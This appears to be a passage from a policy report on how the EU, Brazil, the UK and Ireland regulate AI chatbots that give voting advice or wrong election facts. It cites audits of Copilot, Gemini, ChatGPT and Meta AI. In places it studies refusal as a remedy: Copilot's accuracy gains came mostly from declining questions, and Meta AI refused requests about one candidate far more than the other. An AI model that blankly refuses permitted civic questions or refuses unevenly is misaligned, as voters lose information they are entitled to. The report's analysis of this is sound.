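According to the European Commission, voters cast about 180 million votes in that election, which ran from 6 to 9 June 2024. Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots Misinforming Us About the European Elections?* (2024) describes a test from March 2024. The Berlin-based organisation put ten questions in ten languages to four chatbots (Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and the free and paid versions of ChatGPT), for a total of 400 questions. Half the questions concerned procedure, such as how to register, how to vote by post and where to complain. The testers counted a vague answer as acceptable if it contained nothing false.

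Copilot and Gemini each got 27 out of 100 answers at least partly wrong. Gemini got the election date wrong in four languages. Three of the four chatbots explained how to vote by post in Portugal, although voters there could not do so, according to Democracy Reporting International.

The chatbots were more careful with voting advice than in later tests. When Democracy Reporting International asked whom a voter worried about climate change, immigration or the economy should vote for, the chatbots refused, explained how to form an opinion, or summarised the positions of the groups in the European Parliament. They rarely leaned towards one group. By October 2025 the AP easily got them to recommend parties. Democracy Reporting International had asked one short question at a time, while the AP supplied a full set of opinions, so the different results don't prove that the companies had loosened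 their safeguards.

### What the Commission asked, and what came of it

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent requests for information about generative AI to Bing, Google Search and six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and X. It asked how they were reducing risks such as deepfakes and "hallucinations" (false information that a model makes up).

Twelve days later the Commission published guidelines on elections for services of this size. They are not binding, but a company that departs from them has to show that its own measures work equally well. According to Democracy Reporting International, the draft said that generative AI can produce "incorrect, incoherent, or fabricated information". The final guidelines recommend that companies base answers about elections on reliable sources, such as the electoral authorities, and check that those sources support what the chatbot writes. Companies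 should also warn users about errors, have testers try to make the system fail on election questions before launch, and keep measuring how accurate its answers are.

Most of these recommendations concern facts about voting. A chatbot could give the right polling day, cite the electoral council correctly and still match CDA voters with the PVV. The recommendation to measure accuracy could most easily cover such mistakes, if a company chose to count them.

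Microsoft's reply did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May, just under three weeks before the vote, the Commission ordered the company to hand over internal documents and data about Copilot in Bing and Bing's image generator by 27 May. If Microsoft missed the deadline, it risked daily penalties, and an incorrect or incomplete reply could cost it up to 1 percent of its annual turnover. Unlike the AP's warnings, this request was binding, but it did not require Microsoft to change any of Copilot's answers.

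Democracy Reporting International happened to repeat the procedural half of its test on 22 and 24 May, between the order and the deadline. Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* (2024) gives these results for 50 questions per chatbot:

| Chatbot | Refused | Answered | Wrong or partly wrong | Error rate when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50 | 0 | 0 | – |
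| Copilot | 20 | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 1 | 49 | 14 | 29% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0 | 50 | 12 | 24% |

Copilot made fewer mistakes than ChatGPT only because it refused to answer 20 questions. When it answered, it was wrong more often. In March it had answered all 50 of these questions and got 21 wrong, or 42 percent, so most of its improvement came from refusing. One of its German answers gave a voter the wrong authority and the wrong deadline for a complaint because Copilot relied on an article about company staff council elections.

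The companies' legal duties do not explain these differences well. Google improved most, although the Commission had designated its search engine but not its Gemini chatbot. Google had told Democracy Reporting International after the first test that it would restrict Gemini's answers. OpenAI announced in January 2024 that ChatGPT would direct users to official sources such as the European Parliament's voting site, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024). In May, ChatGPT showed its election disclaimer only some of the time. Microsoft was the only company under a binding order, and its results fell between Google's and OpenAI's.

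The order had had little time to work by then, but the results were much the same in July. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024), an audit by a European non-profit, found that Gemini blocked election questions 98 percent of the time and Copilot 50 percent. The web version of ChatGPT had no additional safeguard for elections. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), who describe the audit in a later paper, tested ten languages and also covered the American presidential election.

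The Commission announced no formal proceedings against Microsoft before Europeans voted. It gained information that the public did not see. Companies responded faster, and in Google's case more thoroughly, when they acted voluntarily after a test was published.

In its second report, Democracy Reporting International began calling the errors "disinformation", arguing that a company that knows about false answers and does nothing accepts their spread. That stretches the word, since nobody at OpenAI wanted Greek voters to believe they had to register. But the argument is legally useful because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects, and a company can hardly call an error unforeseeable after someone has publicly reported it.

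### The duties that come with designation

Under Article 34 of the DSA, OpenAI must assess systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms arising from a very large service, by the day its new duties begin. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The assessment covers elections and civic discourse, as well as illegal content, fundamental rights, public security, public health, the protection of minors and people's well-being.

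This duty suits voting advice better than Article 55 of the AI Act, because the risk need not be intended or specific to the most capable models. Article 34 also requires companies to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. OpenAI therefore could not dismiss a fault that affects only Dutch parties as too local.

The act mentions civic discourse in the same phrase as electoral processes, and the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI already treat a personal party recommendation as something that can influence an election. A narrower reading is still possible, and OpenAI might object that an "electoral process" means registering, voting and counting, none of which a bad party match disturbs.

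Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and the company chooses them. OpenAI could make ChatGPT decline to recommend parties, or it could give ChatGPT the party programmes and improve the matching until it was accurate. The DSA therefore leaves more room for good voting advice than the Commission's draft test for high-risk systems, which favours refusal. But the act sets no numerical threshold for how accurate the matching must be.

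Each year the company must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with these duties (Article 37). If the auditor's opinion is negative or qualified, the company has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. It must publish the audit and the risk assessment within three months of receiving the auditor's report. The Commission receives the risk assessment as soon as it is finished, but voters may not be able to read OpenAI's first one until early 2028, because the first audit can take place up to a year after the duties begin.

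Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. In one, vetted researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks under the DSA or the company's measures against them. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch already uses this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could cover how often ChatGPT recommended each party when answering in Dutch. But the Irish coordinator first has to vet the researchers and approve the request, and OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes. A request made in January would probably come too late for a March election.

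The other route is open to unvetted researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, and covers data that is publicly accessible in the service's interface. This works well for posts on X, which anyone can read, but ChatGPT's conversations are private, so there is much less to collect. Researchers could argue that an answer is publicly accessible if any member of the public can get it by typing a question. If the Commission accepted that, groups such as Liberties would have a legal right to run large automated voter profile tests, even if OpenAI's terms of use forbade them.

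The Commission can fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act, twice the maximum for general-purpose models under the AI Act. In July 2026 it fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). That case was about illegal and counterfeit goods, but the same two duties will apply to any risks ChatGPT poses to elections.

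### Brussels, Dublin and The Hague

Only the Commission can enforce these extra duties. It shares enforcement of the DSA's general rules, such as those on reporting illegal content, with the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company is established. According to the Commission, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán for ChatGPT and the Dutch ACM for Reddit and Roblox, which it designated on the same day. The ACM therefore helps supervise Roblox for the whole EU but has no such role for ChatGPT, even though Dutch voters ask the assistant about Dutch parties.

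The ACM can still ask the Commission to look into ChatGPT if it suspects a breach that affects people in the Netherlands. The DSA sets no deadline for a reply, whereas the AI Office has four months to answer a similar request under the AI Act. The ACM can also include OpenAI in its post-election reviews. OpenAI asks authorities that want to contact it directly to use an online portal and write in English, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

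Investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog. The AliExpress case took 28 months, from March 2024 to July 2026. No campaign lasts that long, so a fine can only influence how a company prepares for the next election.

The Commission can act much faster under Article 70 of the Digital Services Act than under any of its other powers in either act. The article lets it order interim measures in urgent cases if there is a risk of serious damage to users and preliminary evidence of a breach. In April 2024 it only had to announce that it intended to use this power against a rewards programme in TikTok's Lite app, and TikTok suspended the programme two days later. It is doubtful that the power would work for voting advice, because the Commission would need early evidence that OpenAI had failed to assess or reduce the risk, and would have to be willing to act against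 one product in the middle of a national campaign.

Political pressure could make the Commission hesitate. Verfassungsblog describes the United States as preparing a trade investigation over EU technology rules and imposing visa bans on people involved in them, and notes that no independent agency shields the Commission's decisions from such pressure. The Hungarian campaign showed that a Commission order could look like interference from Brussels. An order against OpenAI might also become an issue in a trade dispute, even without any action by OpenAI's lawyers.

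### Is a service that writes answers a search engine?

Search services have to publish their EU user numbers every six months, and OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. The The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* report has the two earliest figures in this table, and OpenAI's own page the latest:

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users | Share of the 45 million threshold |
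|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

OpenAI published its figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that language models could fall under the DSA but that this required "case-by-case" analysis, GDN Online reported. The Commission hoped to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. It was still assessing the question at the end of April, when OpenAI reported 159 million users, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification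 under EU digital law* (2026).

The Commission designated ChatGPT just over ten months after OpenAI published its user numbers in October 2025. For the duties to apply by the Hungarian election of 12 April 2026, it would have had to do so by 12 December 2025, about seven weeks after the numbers came out. That would have been very quick for a new legal question.

The question was whether ChatGPT is an online search engine under Article 3(j), which defines one as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The phrase "in any format" favours designation because it covers written answers. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) adds that ChatGPT relies on ordinary search providers, that websites can opt out of its results much as they can with Google, and that people can make it their browser's default search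 engine. Recital 119 of the AI Act also says that a chatbot could count as a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results into a single output.

The DSA covers "intermediary services", and it is disputed whether ChatGPT is one. The act lists only three kinds, which transmit information provided by others, store it briefly to speed up transmission, or host it for users. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that ChatGPT does not host its answers, because the model, not the user, writes them. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT does host the prompts that users type and expect to find again in their chat history.

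This reply is clever but somewhat strained, because the risk to voters comes from ChatGPT's answers, not from their stored questions. A simpler argument is that Google Search does not fit neatly into any of the three groups either, yet the DSA plainly covers search engines and the Commission designated Google Search in 2023. If a list of links counts as intermediation, a summary of the same websites with links attached is not very different.

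The Commission decided that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts, "including by searching the web". In July it had similarly decided under the Digital Markets Act that chatbots with search functions could qualify for access to Google's search data, according to Search Engine Journal. Verfassungsblog wrote in February that no court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI, so the EU's judges could still disagree with the Commission.

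The European Commission gives the companies four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the additional duties. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, which is effectively the same, since four months from 31 August is 31 December.

### Chats without a web search

ChatGPT does not search the web for every answer. When the woman in Utrecht asks which party suits her, it may look up the party programmes or reply from its training data, and it normally decides which. Lorente and Gardhouse put the share of prompts that lead to a search at 46 percent. This figure deserves caution because, judging by its title, the article they cite for it is about company culture. But clearly many answers involve no search, and it would matter a great deal if the DSA did not apply to them.

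The Commission has not stated publicly which of ChatGPT's functions the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the designation does not appear to separate them. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated because of its social network, not its private messages. On that comparison, ordinary chat could fall outside the designation. But Article 34 also covers "related systems", and they argue that the chat function may be one. The Commission's claim in its announcement that it can examine the functionalities behind a service and "any related system" supports their argument.

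Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even without web access, because the model stores knowledge from much of the internet and retrieves it on request. This is harder to accept because Article 3(j) refers to searching websites, and a model that answers from its training doesn't search any. The argument would also classify almost any language model as a search engine, including one that runs offline on a laptop.

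Treating chat as a related system is the better solution. A Snapchat user knows whether she is reading public posts or writing to a friend, but the woman in Utrecht uses one text box and one model, and ChatGPT may search the web for one answer and not for the next. If the duties applied only when ChatGPT searched, OpenAI could reduce them by making it search less. Its answers about elections would then probably get worse because they would rely on old information, as its answers about Hungarian parties seem to have done.

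Custom GPTs raise a similar question. Paying users can set up these versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and offer them to all registered users in a searchable directory, so someone could use one to publish a voting aid. Lorente and Gardhouse consider this part of ChatGPT an online platform, like an app store, and wanted the Commission to treat the whole service as a mixture of platform and search engine. The Commission designated it only as a search engine. OpenAI should probably still include custom GPTs in its risk assessment, again as a related system, but the DSA's separate rules for platforms may not apply to them.

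### Gemini, Grok, Copilot and Claude

The Next Web reported that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot the Commission designated, so on 31 August 2026 none of its main competitors was designated in its own right. Some of them, however, are part of a larger designated service. The Commission designated Google Search, Bing and Twitter (now X) in April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*.

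| Assistant | Designated itself by 31 August 2026? | Where the strictest DSA duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, as a search engine | The search function, and probably chat as a related system, from January 2027 |
| Gemini | No | Google's AI answers within Google Search, but not the separate Gemini app |
| Copilot | No | Copilot within Bing, but not the separate app or the version in office software |
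| Grok | No | Grok within X, but not the separate app or website |
| Claude | No | Nowhere |

The Commission has already applied the DSA to Grok, the assistant built into X, as well as to Copilot. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. Lorente and Gardhouse did not settle how the act applies to AI functions inside existing search engines, but the 2024 requests to Bing and the Grok case leave little doubt that the Commission considers such functions part of the designated service.

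The result is hard to justify to voters. When a voter in Groningen asks Google Search about local parties, the DSA's strictest rules cover the answer. If he asks the Gemini app, the answer falls outside those rules, even though it may come from the same model. The separate apps could also be designated, as ChatGPT was, if they search the web and reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. Until then, only Article 55 of the AI Act requires their makers to address election risks, and it may not cover matching a voter with the wrong party.

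### A risk assessment for 17 March 2027

The Dutch provincial elections take place about eleven weeks after OpenAI's new duties begin. Voters in twelve provinces will choose the councils that elect the upper house of parliament, and will vote for the water boards on the same day. Each province has its own list of parties, so the problems from the municipal elections could return on a slightly smaller scale.

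The DSA does not prescribe any particular test. An assessment that took the Dutch and Hungarian findings seriously could measure the following:

| What to measure | How | Could outsiders do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether ChatGPT recognises each party's own positions | Voter profiles that copy each party's answers | Yes |
| Whether it names parties that are not on the ballot, or leaves out ones that are | Comparison with the candidate lists of each province | Yes |
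| Whether a refusal lasts | Three follow-up questions after each refusal | Yes |
| Whether it knows who may vote, and how | Factual questions in several languages | Yes |
| How many people ask for voting advice, and when | Counts from company records, without names | No |
| How often real answers rely on a web search | Counts from company records | No |

If 15 parties stand in each of the 12 provinces, there are 180 combinations of party and province. OpenAI could give ChatGPT a profile for each combination and ask separately for advice and for percentages, both with and without a web search. Repeating this ten times would produce 40 answers per profile and 7,200 in total, compared with 200 in the Hungarian test. This is a small job for a company that answers millions of questions a day.

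The sample would be large enough for the national parties. A party that stood everywhere would have 480 answers, and if ChatGPT's true success rate were 90 percent, chance would typically move the result by about 1.4 percentage points. At the same success rate, a regional party such as the FNP, which stands only in Friesland, would have 40 answers, and chance would move its result by nearly 5 points. OpenAI would therefore have to repeat the test more often for such parties, which assistants tend to overlook.

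Factual questions need similar care. A Polish citizen living in Utrecht might ask whether she can vote on 17 March. She can vote for the water board but not for the provincial council, which only Dutch citizens elect, so a plain yes or no would be wrong. In 2024 the chatbots often failed on questions where two sets of rules apply to one person, and they did worst in Portuguese and Turkish. OpenAI should therefore test in Turkish, Polish and English as well as Dutch.

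OpenAI's records would show how many people ask ChatGPT for voting advice, which nobody outside the company can find out. Even a poor success rate would hardly matter if only 200 people asked in the last week, but a fault affecting one party in one province might be worth fixing overnight if 200,000 did.

January is too early for a final result, because Dutch parties hand in their candidate lists only about six weeks before the vote. OpenAI could test the national parties in January, add the regional ones in February, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model during the campaign. It should also run part of the test before StemWijzer and Kieskompas open to the public. Once they open, ChatGPT could find the parties' answers online, so a good result might show only that it had looked them up. That would be fine for voters in the last weeks, but it would be weak evidence of how well ChatGPT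 answered before then.

OpenAI would then have to decide under Article 35 how to respond to the results. It might set a minimum success rate for every party in a province. If ChatGPT fell below the minimum for any party, it would stop recommending parties in that province and refer people to a voting advice application until OpenAI had fixed the fault. Setting the minimum for each party matters because the average could be high even if the FNP never appeared.

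OpenAI doesn't have to do all this. It could write a few general paragraphs about elections and report that ChatGPT points users to official sources. The Commission could then ask why the company had not measured a fault that public tests had found in several countries, and the 2024 election guidelines would support that question. But the Commission would have to read the assessment and ask within weeks, and the audit would come much later.

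### Two acts for one assistant

The model inside ChatGPT also falls under Article 55 of the AI Act, so OpenAI could in theory have to assess the same election risk twice. *Recital 118* in the AI Act's preamble, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, is meant to prevent this. When a company builds a model into a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk management rules apply. Authorities should then presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

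A model that helps someone develop a biological weapon may well pose a risk the DSA does not cover, since the DSA was not written with that danger in mind. But Article 34 of the DSA names elections, so once OpenAI has properly assessed ChatGPT's effect on them under the DSA, the AI Office will probably have little reason to demand a second assessment under Article 55 of the AI Act.

The presumption, however, cannot sensibly apply before January 2027, because OpenAI does not owe a DSA assessment until then. It also should not extend to other products that use the same model. If a small Dutch company builds a voting aid on OpenAI's model, an assessment of ChatGPT reveals little about how that tool behaves. And if a court decided that chats without a web search fell outside the designation, the presumption would no longer cover them, and they would again fall under Article 55, with its narrower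 idea of systemic risk.

ChatGPT as a system also has two supervisors within the Commission, the staff who enforce the DSA and the AI Office. The amended rules on EUR-Lex allow the AI Office to order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant data, and to inspect the company's offices. Companies that do not comply can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of their average daily income or turnover. An order to keep data would be especially useful after an election, when it could preserve records of ChatGPT's recommendations before they disappeared.

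These powers will be of little use for the elections of March 2027, because the high-risk requirements start only in December 2027. Until then, of the two acts, only the DSA will impose a duty that clearly covers ChatGPT and elections. After that, both acts could apply to the same answers if ChatGPT counts as high-risk. According to Recital 32 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the authorities should take earlier fines for the same conduct into account so that the total stays proportionate.

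The same recital lets the Commission's DSA staff ask the AI Office for its opinion on a risk assessment. But information collected under the DSA and the AI Act stays separate unless the company agrees otherwise. An AI Office official could therefore help judge OpenAI's figures on party recommendations, then have to request the same figures again before acting on them under the AI Act. The restriction prevents data that companies hand over for one purpose from being used to charge them for another, but it would cause delays during a campaign.

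Small voting aids such as keus.nl will never reach 45 million users. If a new one recommends Limburg parties to voters in Friesland in March 2027, neither the DSA's strictest duties nor the high-risk requirements will apply to it. The separate Gemini app and Claude will also remain outside those rules unless the Commission designates them. If OpenAI responds to its new duties by making ChatGPT refuse all voting advice, voters can ask Gemini or Claude instead.

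## Brazil's ban on chatbot voting advice and the powers of European electoral authorities

On 2 March 2026, seven months before a general election, Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal (TSE) voted unanimously to forbid AI assistants from recommending candidates or parties. The Brazilian rule bans such advice outright, whereas European laws cover it indirectly, through provisions on personal data, intended purposes or systemic risk. The ban had much less effect than its wording suggests. Most of the large assistants kept ranking candidates, and the only order known to have been applied to an assistant during the campaign was based on a different article.

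### What the rule forbids

The ban is a paragraph that the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added to the court's general rules on campaigning. It binds companies that offer AI systems over the internet. Even when a user asks for advice, their systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or coalitions. They also may not give opinions, recommend a vote or favour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly". The same paragraph forbids AI-made sexual images of candidates and campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

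The ban makes whoever offers the assistant responsible. Under its wording, Mark Keus would probably have been responsible for keus.nl, and Anthropic, whose model he used, would not. The intentions of the company offering the assistant are irrelevant, so OpenAI could not rely on the best argument it has under the AI Act, that voting advice is not an intended purpose of ChatGPT.

The rule may also apply to tools other than chatbots, because it covers AI "or equivalent technology" and tools like StemWijzer rank parties. A fixed questionnaire with a points system is hardly equivalent to a language model, but the resolution has no exception for such tools.

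The ban also names no penalty for a company that breaks it. Brazilian law sets fines of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for unlawful online campaigning, but they apply to the user responsible for the content and to a candidate who knew about it. A private answer from ChatGPT usually involves neither. According to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, the only sanction the court can impose directly is withdrawing a company's permission to sell election advertising, which matters to Meta and the video app Kwai but not to OpenAI. Any other sanction requires a party or a prosecutor to bring a case. Legal experts quoted by The Rio Times complained that the court's AI rules put more of the burden on social media than on AI developers.

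### Why an electoral court could write it

Brazil's election law gives the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) until 5 March of an election year to issue all the instructions needed to carry out the law. The court also judges election disputes, so it can write a rule in March and apply it in October without waiting for parliament or another authority.

The court's president put Justice Nunes Marques in charge of the revision on 15 December 2025. The court held a public hearing on 4 February and received 326 suggestions on the campaigning rules alone. The vote came eleven weeks after the work began. By comparison, the AI Act's rule on election systems will first apply more than three years after its adoption. In TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), Justice Toffoli credits this delegation with allowing faster responses than ordinary legislation could.

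The brief justification for the ban reflects the speed of the decision. Nunes Marques justified it in a single clause, as a way to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide on their vote, and did not discuss whether some voters might benefit from advice.

The arrangement also concentrates a lot of power. Nunes Marques drafted the ban, and by July he was president of the court and signed the order on how companies must show that they comply. Most European countries would separate these roles, for good reason, since a governing party that captured such a court would control both the rule and its enforcement.

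### What the assistants did next

Six weeks after the vote, chatbots were still answering the question "who is the best candidate?", according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. The best measurements come from the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), which tested seven assistants in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. It asked whom to vote for, who was the best candidate for president or for governor of five states, and who was best on crime, health and the economy. Each question went into a new conversation on a fresh free account. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked candidates:

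| Assistant | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

ITS Rio points out that the average rose, when the court wanted it to fall. But Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. The average of the other six assistants fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. Meta had replaced the model behind its assistant in April, which ITS Rio thinks may explain the change. The samples are also small. Most of the percentages fit eleven counted answers per assistant, so ChatGPT's rise from 82 to 91 percent amounts to one answer. The ban had probably made little difference by May, but there is no good evidence that it backfired.

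These figures also don't measure how often assistants told people whom to vote for, because ITS Rio, with no case law to go on, counted any ranking by any criterion as a breach. In one answer, Claude declined to name the best candidate but listed the main candidates with their poll standings, much as newspapers do every week. The ban's wording arguably covers this list, since it puts some candidates before others, but the answer is very different from ChatGPT steering Tisza supporters to DK in Hungary.

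Such lists can still do harm by leaving out candidates. Few of the assistants mentioned the presidential candidates with the lowest poll ratings, such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias. Assistants similarly tended to leave out local parties in the Netherlands.

A later test by the campaign group Eko, run when the ban had been in force for almost four months, covered facts as well as advice. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers posed as three invented voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one with no stated preferences, and asked four assistants the same 25 questions. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that 24 percent of Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly wrong, compared with 12 percent for ChatGPT and Grok and 8 percent for Gemini. Some answers recommended candidates, and some changed with the voter's politics.

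### Compliance plans and a slow inquiry

The court supervised the companies mainly by requiring documents from them. Its March resolution required internet companies to submit compliance plans with measurable indicators and deadlines. An order of 28 July set out the details and let companies keep data about their AI secret, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026). The order applied to platforms with more than 5 million users in Brazil, according to Sacchitiello's *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições* (2026). Mendes's *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (2026) reports that eleven platforms had filed plans by early September and that the plans mentioned ways to avoid recommending votes.

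OpenAI filed its plan on 16 August, seven weeks before the first round. The public version, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), leaves out some passages but has more than 70 pages, about 30 of them on the governance of AI systems.

The plan covers ordinary chats, web search and custom GPTs. OpenAI warns that the same question can produce different answers and that its safeguards cannot guarantee that every answer is accurate. This warning is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that bans all recommendations. OpenAI also denies responsibility for apps that other companies run inside ChatGPT. If the court accepted this, a Brazilian start-up could offer a voting aid in ChatGPT, and only the start-up would be responsible for its advice.

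Prosecutors could act more directly. The federal prosecution service signed a cooperation agreement with ITS Rio in which it agreed to analyse the institute's chatbot tests and contact companies that broke the rules (MPF, 2026). In July, four civil society groups asked the electoral prosecutors to sue over ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The prosecutors opened an inquiry and asked six AI companies for preliminary comments. On 27 August, five weeks before the vote, they were still gathering information and asked the court what it had learned in its own meetings with the companies.

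Bahia Notícias blames a staff shortage at the court and the fact that every user gets a different answer. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, similarly argued in August that Brazil had a rule but no public tests of whether chatbots complied with it.

### The fine against Meta

The court could move much faster once somebody sued. During the campaign, the coalition supporting President Lula accused Meta of restricting the reach of its posts. The court issued seventeen urgent orders that applied until the end of the second round on 25 October, with daily fines for disobedience. One required Meta AI to apply the same criteria to both remaining candidates.

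According to Meta's own data, cited in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), Meta AI refused 24.7 percent of requests relating to one candidate and 98.1 percent of those relating to the other before Meta took corrective measures. It was therefore about forty times as likely to answer a request about the first candidate. The requests were not necessarily for voting advice, but the figures show that refusing to answer, the usual remedy for biased advice, can itself be badly biased.

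On 10 November the court fined Meta R$7.5 million, based on R$500,000 a day for three days and R$1 million a day for six. Maia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*, reports that Meta had missed deadlines and supplied incomplete information. The judges also objected that some of the information was in a foreign language or in totals too general to check. They did not find that Meta had meant to help either candidate. The money goes to the fund that finances political parties, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026).

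This is the best example so far of an electoral authority forcing a company to change an assistant before people voted. But the court relied on a general duty of care for the integrity of elections, in article 9-D of its campaigning rules, not on the new ban. The fast procedure leaves no room for expert examination, so the judges could not commission their own test and depended on the figures Meta chose to disclose. Meta submitted its consolidated report only after the second round, too late for the court to establish in time how fully the company had complied.

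### The United Kingdom: three regulators and a gap

The UK Electoral Commission registers parties, oversees campaign money and enforces the rule that digital campaign material must show who is behind it. It does not write election law or judge disputes about results, and it has no power to rule on whether political claims are true. When the BBC found assistants recommending parties to fictional Welsh voters in May 2026, the Commission had no legal basis for ordering OpenAI or xAI to change their assistants' answers.

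The Commission could act in two less likely situations. If a party bought an advertisement in ChatGPT, the advertisement would need to name the party. If a company deliberately set its assistant to promote one party, the Commission might treat this as campaigning and apply the spending rules. Even then, its fines have long been capped at £20,000 per offence, a small sum for OpenAI. In 2025 the government proposed raising the limit to £500,000.

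The Commission also has a duty to promote public awareness of elections, so it can warn voters much as the AP did. Its advice on AI before the 2024 general election was about deepfakes and misleading campaign material, not assistants that unintentionally give wrong answers.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has far greater powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can demand information and fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In November 2024 it explained that AI tools which search several websites can count as search services under the act, almost two years before the European Commission took a similar view of ChatGPT. But the act's duties mainly concern illegal content and the protection of children, and telling Lauren, the Welsh lorry driver, to vote for a party that doesn't suit her is neither illegal nor a danger to children.

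The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, can order OpenAI directly to change how the company uses British voters' political opinions. Unlike its Dutch counterpart, the ICO does not have to work through a lead authority in Dublin, because the UK has left the EU. But UK data protection law is otherwise close to the GDPR and has the same limits when applied to voting advice.

### Ireland: orders designed for posts

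Ireland's Electoral Commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, started work in 2023. The powers set out for it in the Electoral Reform Act 2022 are closer to those of the Brazilian court. The act lets it monitor online information during campaigns and provides for orders to remove disinformation, publish corrections or label content. However, the government did not bring all of these powers into force with the rest of the act. For the June 2024 elections, the Commission relied on a voluntary framework for online platforms, which covered voting information, political advertising and deceptive AI content.

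Ireland's Electoral Commission would struggle to regulate voting advice even with all its powers in force. The Electoral Reform Act 2022 was written for posts that many people can see. A platform can take down a false post about polling hours, but ChatGPT's answer to one voter in Cork has its effect as soon as she reads it. The act also requires disinformation to show an apparent intent to deceive, and the testers in the Netherlands and Hungary found no such intent. A correction could work for a recurring factual mistake, such as the wrong polling day, but would make little sense for a party recommendation that differs in every conversation.

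| Authority | What it can order | Would this deal with a wrong party match? |
|---|---|---|
| TSE, Brazil | No ranking or recommending; equal treatment of candidates, with daily fines | It removes the advice but does not correct it |
| Electoral Commission, UK | Compliance with rules on campaign money and labels | No |
| Ofcom, UK | Action against illegal content and harm to children | No |
| ICO, UK | Changes to the use of personal data | Rarely |
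| Electoral Commission, Ireland | Removal, correction or labelling, where the powers are in force | Only some factual errors |

The British parliament could pass a ban like Brazil's. A single EU country would find this harder. In a 2023 case brought by Google, Meta and TikTok against Austria's media regulator, the EU Court of Justice held that a member state may not impose general obligations on online services established in another. A Dutch ban would therefore probably not bind OpenAI, which is established in Ireland. The Netherlands could ask for measures against a particular service, but a general rule would have to come from Ireland or the EU.

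### Is silence better than bad advice?

The ban's clearest advantage is speed. The TSE needed eleven weeks, and it did not have to prove that an assistant had changed anyone's vote or define a good match between voter and party. A ban also spares officials from judging whether the PVV or the CDA suits a given voter, which few people want a government to decide.

Only part of the ban is as clear as its supporters can claim. "Do not recommend a vote" is easy to understand, but "Do not prioritise, directly or indirectly" is unclear because almost any answer has to mention one party first. Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free expression organisation, welcomed parts of the new campaigning rules but found ambiguities and gaps that the court would have to resolve. Without a ruling on lists based on polls, neither the companies nor ITS Rio could know exactly what was prohibited.

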